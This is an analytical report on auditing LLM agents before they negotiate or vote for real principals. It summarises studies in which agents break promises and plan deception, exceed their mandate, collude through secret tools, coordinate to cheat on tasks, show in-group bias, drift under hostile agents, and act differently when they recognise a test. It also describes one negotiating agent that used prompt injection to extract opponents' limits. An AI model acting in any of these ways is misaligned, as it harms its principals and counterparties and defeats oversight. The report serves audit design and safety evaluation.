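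Duffy and colleagues tracked eight games per model. Under the same assumptions, those games provide only as much information as about 33 independent promises. The gap between Gemini and Kimi K2 is then about 1.3 standard errors, which could easily be chance. The true correlation may be lower than assumed, and it may differ between models, since Kimi K2's rate varied less from game to game than the others'. The researchers could calculate the correlation from their data.

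Longer games would help very little. With a correlation of 0.2 between promises in the same game, even a game with an unlimited number of promises gives no more information than five independent promises, so researchers would still need at least 30 games.

### What private reasoning adds

Private plans and diaries can help show whether an agent meant to keep a promise, but the result depends on the exact rule for comparing them with its actions. In *When Agents Lie*, the formula for planned deception includes any broken announcement that differed from the private plan, while the accompanying text also requires the final action to match the plan. If an agent plans to contribute nothing, announces five tokens and then contributes two, this is planned deception under the formula but not under the definition in the text.

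A log can also omit something that affected the choice. In the single-round games mentioned earlier, from *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), nine models broke their assigned promises in 56.6% of scenarios. GPT-5.1 rated the reasoning behind 20,428 broken promises on a five-point scale of awareness, and most of it showed no awareness of deceiving anyone. The researchers conclude that the models were mainly pursuing payoffs without reflecting on the promise.

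The ratings are weak evidence that the models were unaware. The instructions asked for only brief reasoning, and an agent that wrote "the expensive dish pays more" would get the lowest rating for not mentioning its announcement, even though the announcement was in the prompt it had just read. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't capture reasoning the model doesn't write down. The models also hadn't made the promises themselves, so they may have been less likely to discuss them.

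The reason an agent writes down for a choice may not be what caused it. An agent can also give a convincing reason for voting against its ally and still vote differently when researchers replay the same day. Researchers can't tell from a single log how likely the agent was to vote the other way.

Logs can be useful even if they don't record what caused an agent's actions. Researchers could test on held-out games whether an agent's diary predicts its next betrayal better than the board and public messages do. If it did, the diary would be a useful warning sign, though it could still fail in a new setting, where the same words might not go with the same actions.

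## What would an audit have to show before agents negotiate for real parties?

By late 2026, some agents can spend money without asking anyone first. On Amazon's AWS Marketplace, a company can give an agent a budget and rules for choosing software, and the agent makes the purchase itself (Shao, 2026, *AWS Marketplace lets AI agents buy software autonomously*). This is **delegation**, which means letting an agent negotiate, promise or vote with real effect for a person, party or state. That person, party or state is the agent's **principal**, and the goals and limits it sets are the agent's **mandate**.

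An agent that only drafts text or gives advice has no authority to commit its principal. With more authority, an agent may negotiate while a person approves each step. Customers of Lio, a start-up that sells purchasing agents, usually start with this arrangement, according to 鲍's *a16z对话：企业级软件都将被AI Agent重做一遍* (October 2026), a report on an interview with Lio's chief executive, Vladimir Keil. As customers gain confidence, they let the agent negotiate alone over thousands of dollars, then tens or even hundreds of thousands. People stay involved in supplier contracts worth hundreds of millions. This is a vendor's own account, but PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) also describes agents that close deals with suppliers while companies are still deciding how much authority to give them.

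In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, agents traded people's belongings on Slack without going back to their principals for approval. Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once, and participants exchanged real goods in one of them. The stakes were low. The items included a snowboard and a bag of 19 ping-pong balls, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Ran a Marketplace and Bots Closed Every Deal*. Of the participants, 46% said they would pay for a similar service.

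These cases are all commercial. No party, parliament or foreign ministry appears to have given an agent authority to make promises or cast votes on its behalf. A politician who asks a model to draft a clause still decides whether to accept it. The evidence on what goes wrong when agents have authority therefore comes from buying and selling.

Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes a buyer who wanted to spend $500 on an iPhone. The buyer's agent negotiated the price down from about $1,000 to $900 and committed the buyer to paying it. An agent can also cost its principal money without breaking any limit. In simulated retail negotiations, buyers whose agents were weaker than the sellers' paid about 2% more than they would have with equally capable agents.

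Keil argues that the risk is almost zero for purchases below $50,000, because companies lack the staff to negotiate these at all. This assumes that the agent can't do worse than accept the seller's first offer, but it could order the wrong quantity or reveal what the company would pay for its next purchase.

### What a negotiation competition found

For *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues recruited 253 people to write instructions for negotiating agents. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, so any consistent differences between them came from the instructions. Each agent negotiated with every other over a rental contract, a job offer and the price of a chair. The first version of the study covers about 120,000 negotiations, and the published version covers more than 180,000, according to Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*.

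GPT-4.5 rated each set of instructions for warmth and dominance. Warm agents reached more deals and left a better impression on their counterparts. They also earned more points overall in the rental and job negotiations, where both sides could gain by trading concessions. But among negotiations that ended in a deal, warm agents earned less and dominant agents earned more.

Whether a principal should want a warm agent therefore depends on what happens if the talks fail. Suppose a warm agent closes 80% of its deals at an average of 50 points, and a colder one closes 60% at an average of 60. If a failed negotiation earns nothing, the warm agent averages 40 points and the colder one 36. If the principal can get 30 points elsewhere, the warm agent averages 46 and the colder one 48. A party that would do well in opposition has such an alternative, so an audit that rewards only agreement could favour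 the wrong agent for it.

The agent that claimed the most value for itself used **prompt injection**, hiding commands in its messages that made its opponents reveal their bargaining positions. Whenever they then offered less than they had revealed they could, it asked "how am I supposed to do that?" Its opponents rated the experience among the worst 4% in the competition, and because of those ratings it did not win the overall prize.

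Before each negotiation, the overall winner wrote a plan covering its priorities, its walk-away point and what the other side might want. Its instructions also included safeguards to stop opponents from reading the plan. It reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations and ranked in the 93rd percentile for value claimed.

We can learn a lot about bargaining from these results but very little about alliances, because each negotiation had two sides and ended with the deal. No agent had to keep a promise afterwards or choose between partners. GPT-4o-mini is also an old and fairly small model, and newer models may resist the same injection. An auditor would have to test this, because the person who wrote the injecting agent reported working for a company that sells AI negotiation systems.

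### Four claims an audit should support

| Claim | Test | Records needed | Result that should stop deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent stays within its mandate | Opponents push it past its limits and try to extract them | The written mandate, every message and the final terms | It commits its principal beyond a limit or reveals a confidential one |
| It keeps authorised promises | Researchers make breaking a promise more profitable | The promise, the private plan and the action | It makes an authorised promise that it already plans to break |
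| It doesn't favour other agents for irrelevant reasons | Researchers swap the agents' labels and leave their offers unchanged | Who received each offer, vote or concession | The swap changes how it treats them by more than an agreed margin |
| It doesn't join others against its principal | Another agent proposes a secret deal that would harm the principal | Private messages and the agent's report to its principal | It accepts under any wording, or hides the proposal |

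The mandate test is easiest when the limit is a number. A program can compare every offer with the budget before sending it, which would have blocked the $900 iPhone offer. Political limits are usually in words, such as a promise to protect small rural schools, so someone has to judge whether a clause respects them. Clause tracing can help, because the method that Van Mulders and colleagues used distinguishes a demand that an agent weakened in its opening statement from one that it gave up during the talks. A party would want to know about both, but only the second is a response to what the other parties said.

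An agent that rejected every proposal would pass the mandate test, so the auditor should also report how often the agent reaches a deal when one exists within its limits.

The three-stage record in *When Agents Lie* is a good model for auditing promises because it shows what the agent planned before it announced anything. The auditor would add the payoff and wording tests and a known last round. The principal may care little about the result, since it can gain when its own agent breaks a promise. The other side needs this evidence and may have to refuse to negotiate without it.

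The principal must also have authorised the promise. If an agent offers a minister's resignation without permission and then keeps its word, it passes the promise test but fails the mandate test. A log of who authorised each promise prevents auditors from mistaking a kept promise for an authorised one. If the principal changes its instructions after the agent has made a promise, the agent should tell its counterpart before acting differently.

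### Favouritism that a count of actions misses

*Human-Like In-Group Bias in Instruction-Tuned Language Model Agents* (Lee, 2026) shows how an audit can analyse the right log incorrectly. Each simulation split 20 agents equally between two groups with the meaningless names Kappa and Tilon. On every turn, the program paired an agent with another at random, and the agent chose one of six actions: compliment, cooperate, stay neutral, gossip, criticise or offer an alliance. The program used these actions to update the agents' trust in each other, on a scale from 0 to 1. Lee ran 360 simulations of 500 turns each, with six models of 7 to 12 billion parameters.

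When the group names were hidden, agents trusted both groups about equally. When the names were visible, agents on every model came to trust their own group more than the other, by between 0.014 and 0.100. They mostly did this by giving their own group more compliments or cooperation, while treating the other group neutrally rather than with hostility. With Falcon, for example, trust within a group was 0.67 whether or not the names were visible, but trust in the other group was 0.62 when they were visible.

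An auditor who only counted how often each type of action occurred would probably miss Llama's favouritism toward its own group. Llama gave compliments 11.9 percentage points more often to its own group than to the other. But showing the names changed Llama's overall share of any one action by at most 0.6 points, and no model criticised or gossiped more.

An auditor can see the bias by checking who received each action. Llama gave compliments on about 85% of its turns, so the gap between the two groups is roughly 91% against 79%. If the actions were independent, about 135 towards each group would give an 80% chance of detecting this gap, and a single 500-turn simulation contains well over 200 actions towards each. The auditor can run this check on existing data, without a judge, by counting the actions towards each group separately.

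Reading the agents' reasons would be less reliable. When the names were visible, only 6.9% to 30.5% of the written reasons mentioned a group. Lee interprets these mentions as deliberate use of group identity, but an agent may mention a name simply because it appears in the prompt.

The final trust gaps depend partly on Lee's program, which showed agents their trust scores and so let small preferences build up. Lee therefore treats the difference per turn as the main result. The study also didn't test any leading models, and in Chen's experiments some newer models divided points evenly between groups. An auditor shouldn't assume that a particular agent has this bias, but the check is easy enough to run on every agent.

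Hiding the labels may be a partial remedy. When Lee named only the acting agent's group and its partner's, and left group names out of the list of trust scores, 34% to 80% of the bias remained. The labels would therefore have to disappear completely, which is hardly possible when agents represent known parties.

A party's agent also has good reasons to treat some agents better than others. It might offer more to a likely coalition partner, or less to an agent that has broken promises. The principal should write down which reasons count before the test begins, since almost any preference can seem justified afterwards. A certificate from a previous audit might also act as a label. Soffer and colleagues told models that their peers were safety-aligned, which changed how much the models conformed overall but didn't remove their bias between groups.

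### Secret deals

Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, offered 12 models a secret advantage that they could share with one other player. Ten almost always accepted, even though the offer described the advantage as unfair to the others. The other two refused this offer but accepted at least some of the time when the description was neutral. An audit that uses only one wording could therefore approve an agent that would collude under another.

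However, the agents in this study colluded against rival players, not against a principal. Some principals might welcome such collusion, as companies in a price-fixing cartel do. The study is a good reason to run the test in the table, but we can't predict the result from it. Refusing isn't always a sign of good judgment, since one of the two models that refused the unfair offer also refused help that was open to every player.

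Agents may also find partners that nobody offered them. Santos Paulo (2026) reports in *‘Oh my god!’: 1,206 AIs built their own secret chatroom* that in July 2026, 1,206 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation found each other through a shared message board and coordinated to cheat on their tasks.

### Why testing one model alone isn't enough

Three studies from 2026 give auditors good reasons not to assume that agents that are safe when tested separately will also be safe as a group.

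*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations in which pairs of agents from a larger group repeatedly try to choose the same word from two options. Every agent in a group runs on the same model and remembers its last five encounters. The group can exaggerate the model's own preference, develop one where the model had none, or reverse it. For one pair of words, a single Llama agent preferred one word, but groups of six or more tended to settle on the other. An auditor who tested this choice with five agents would not have seen the reversal.

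Models that behave alike on their own can also settle on different words in groups. When tested alone, all four models had nearly the same preference between "her" and "his". Groups running on Qwen and Phi settled on "her", while groups running on GPT-4o and Llama settled on "his". To simulate large groups, Flint and colleagues measured how likely a model was to choose each word after every possible memory, then drew choices from those probabilities instead of calling the model each time.

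In *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*, Magistrali and Shani (2026) studied a decision with more at stake, in which groups of 12 agents, all running on Llama 3.1 8B, either passed a security alert to a person or dismissed it. Two of the alerts differed only in one minor record. A single agent dismissed them at rates about 4 percentage points apart. In groups, the gap grew to 28 points and reversed. When agents could read each other's reasons, the gap almost disappeared.

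The instructions in both studies rewarded agents for matching their partners, so we should expect them to conform. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026), the prompt contained no such incentive, but groups of 50 Gemma 3 agents still moved towards one opinion when they started evenly split, and towards the opposite opinion when enough of them held it at the start. In coalition talks, parties may reach different agreements depending on who speaks first, or someone could tip the group by adding agents to one side. An auditor should vary the starting positions as well as the models.

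Magistrali and Shani also found a way to predict some of these effects. They first ran groups with no hostile agents and recorded how often an agent dismissed an alert after seeing anywhere from zero to five dismissals in its memory. Then they calculated what would happen if *k* of the 12 agents always dismissed. If the honest agents dismiss at rate *m*, the share of dismissals that an agent sees is about

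((12 − *k*)*m* + *k*)/12

With four hostile agents and *m* = 0.654, the share of dismissals is (8 × 0.654 + 4)/12, or about 0.77. According to the recorded responses, agents who see that share will dismiss 65.4% of the time. This rate equals *m*, so it is the forecast.

| Hostile agents out of 12 | Forecast dismissals by honest agents | Actual dismissals |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 59.9% | 60.6% |
| 4 | 65.4% | 65.8% |
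| 5 | 68.0% | 68.5% |

Magistrali and Shani recorded the forecasts before they ran these attacks, and all three were within 1 point. That is a good result, since a constant forecast of 60% would have missed by more than 8 points with five hostile agents. But the test covered only one small model and one alert, and earlier attacks with other numbers of hostile agents had helped them choose the type of model to use.

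An auditor could use the same method to decide which attacks deserve an expensive test. The average dismissal rate moved back towards its original level after the hostile agents left, which is encouraging for a group that handles a stream of alerts. That recovery would be less help to a party whose agent had signed a coalition agreement while the hostile agents were present.

### What full coverage would cost

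Suppose an agent plays 300 independent games without betraying anyone. If its true betrayal rate were 1% per game, the chance of this would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. If the judge misses half of all betrayals, the limit rises to about 2%. If the games aren't independent, they provide less information than this calculation assumes.

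Even an agent that betrays someone in only 1% of negotiations has an 87% chance of doing so at least once in a year if it conducts 200. To bring the limit down to 0.1%, the auditor needs about 3,000 games.

The 300 games also cover only one group of models. Diplomacy has seven seats. If six models are available and any model can fill more than one seat, there are 792 possible combinations. Testing each 300 times would take 237,600 games.

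| What the audit covers | Line-ups | Games at 300 each |
|---|---|---|
| The principal's own model in one seat, any models in the other six | 462 | 138,600 |
| All line-ups, ignoring who sits where | 792 | 237,600 |
| All line-ups, counting which model plays which party | 279,936 | about 84 million |

At an assumed $5 per game, the games in the middle row would cost about $1.2 million and those in the last row about $420 million. Each new version of a model or change to an agent's instructions would add line-ups. In the negotiation competition, the instructions accounted for all the systematic differences between agents.

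### Sampling, searching and limiting authority

The auditor could instead draw line-ups at random, in the proportions expected in real use. If 300 games with random line-ups contain no betrayal, the average betrayal rate across all 792 line-ups is below about 1%. But an average can hide one very bad line-up. If one line-up always ended in betrayal and the rest never did, a random sample of 300 games would miss it 68% of the time.

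If trouble arises only between two models at a time, the auditor could run fewer games. Six line-ups would be enough, each containing all six models with a different one repeated. Every game would then include all 15 pairs of different models, and each model would meet a copy of itself in one line-up. Playing 300 games with each line-up would test every pair at least 300 times. That makes 1,800 games, less than 1% of the full total.

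That plan would miss any problem that arises only with three or more copies of one model. Flint and colleagues' result with groups of six shows that such problems can occur, so the auditor should also test some line-ups with many copies of the same model.

An auditor can also search for the worst case by paying people, or instructing other models, to find an opponent, offer or starting position that makes the agent fail. The negotiation competition wasn't set up as such a search, but one participant found that prompt injection worked. A successful search shows that a failure is possible but not how common it is. An unsuccessful one may only mean that the searchers weren't good enough, so the audit report should describe who searched, for how long and with what access.

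A search for weaknesses works well alongside a random sample of games, which auditors can use to estimate how often those weaknesses matter in ordinary use. After the developer fixes a weakness, the auditor needs to have different people search again, since the agent may have learned to resist only the attack that exposed it.

The principal can also limit what an agent may do, so the audit has less to show. If the agent can't lose more than $2,000 in one negotiation and fails at most 1% of the time, the expected loss is at most $20 per negotiation. The principal has to limit the total loss too, because an agent that can lose $2,000 in each of a thousand negotiations can lose $2 million.

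Coalition talks have no such ceiling, since one vote can bring down a government. A party could let its agent exchange proposals but require a person to approve every promise and cast every vote. But even an agent with no power to sign anything can reveal its party's fallback position, which the party can't take back. And a person who approves 200 clauses in an afternoon may have read only the agent's summaries. The auditor should therefore test the agent and its approver together, for example by inserting a clause that breaks the mandate and checking whether the person notices.

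### Does any law require these tests?

No law or public commitment in force in December 2026 appears to require testing groups of agents before they negotiate for real parties. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate each model, including by trying to make it fail, but doesn't expressly require them to test how several agents behave together. The Act's voluntary code of practice lists collusion between AI systems as a possible source of risk. This may encourage some group tests, but the code doesn't specify how many games to run or what result should stop deployment.

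Santos Paulo also reports that OpenAI has published a framework for tracking, investigating and disclosing cases of misalignment, which concerns failures that have already happened. A party that wants a group of agents tested in advance would have to require this in its contract with the provider or agree on a test with the other parties in the talks. A joint audit makes more sense because a group's behaviour depends on everyone's agents, and no party can test the others' agents without their cooperation.

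### Do games predict what agents will do in real talks?

A sceptic could accept all of these tests and still object that an agent's behaviour in a game tells us little about how it would act in real negotiations. Games usually tell agents to win, and nobody suffers if they lie. Models can also often recognise a published experiment from its instructions. An agent might therefore betray its allies in a game because betrayal is part of the game, or behave well in an audit because it recognises that it is being tested.

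This is a strong objection to treating a pass as proof of safety, but a weaker defence of an agent that fails. If an agent breaks promises it was authorised to make whenever doing so earns more points, its principal needs a reason to expect better when the reward is a ministry or a lower price. Real principals also tell their agents to get the best result they can.

Vaccaro and colleagues provide some direct evidence of how well tests with agents carry over to people. They compared the ratings that agents and people gave after negotiating and found a correlation of 0.54, which means the agents' ratings account for about 29% of the variation in people's ratings. Tests with agents are therefore informative, but far from sufficient to replace tests with people.

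Auditors can make their tests more realistic by running an agent alongside real talks without giving it any authority. The agent receives the same documents as the human negotiator and records what it would have offered, promised and accepted. But the other parties respond to the human's moves, not the agent's, so the agent's record becomes less informative as the talks go on. *Project Deal* avoids that problem because its agents completed four full markets, and participants didn't learn until afterwards which one was real. Researchers could use the same design with low stakes to check whether agents keep their promises equally often in real and simulated markets.

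The auditor should also make predictions that real use can disprove, as Magistrali and Shani did for their attacks. Suppose an audit predicts that an agent will break at most 1% of its authorised promises, and the agent breaks four of its first 100. If the prediction were right and the promises were independent, four or more would be broken only about 2% of the time. The principal should then withdraw the agent's authority until someone can explain the difference.
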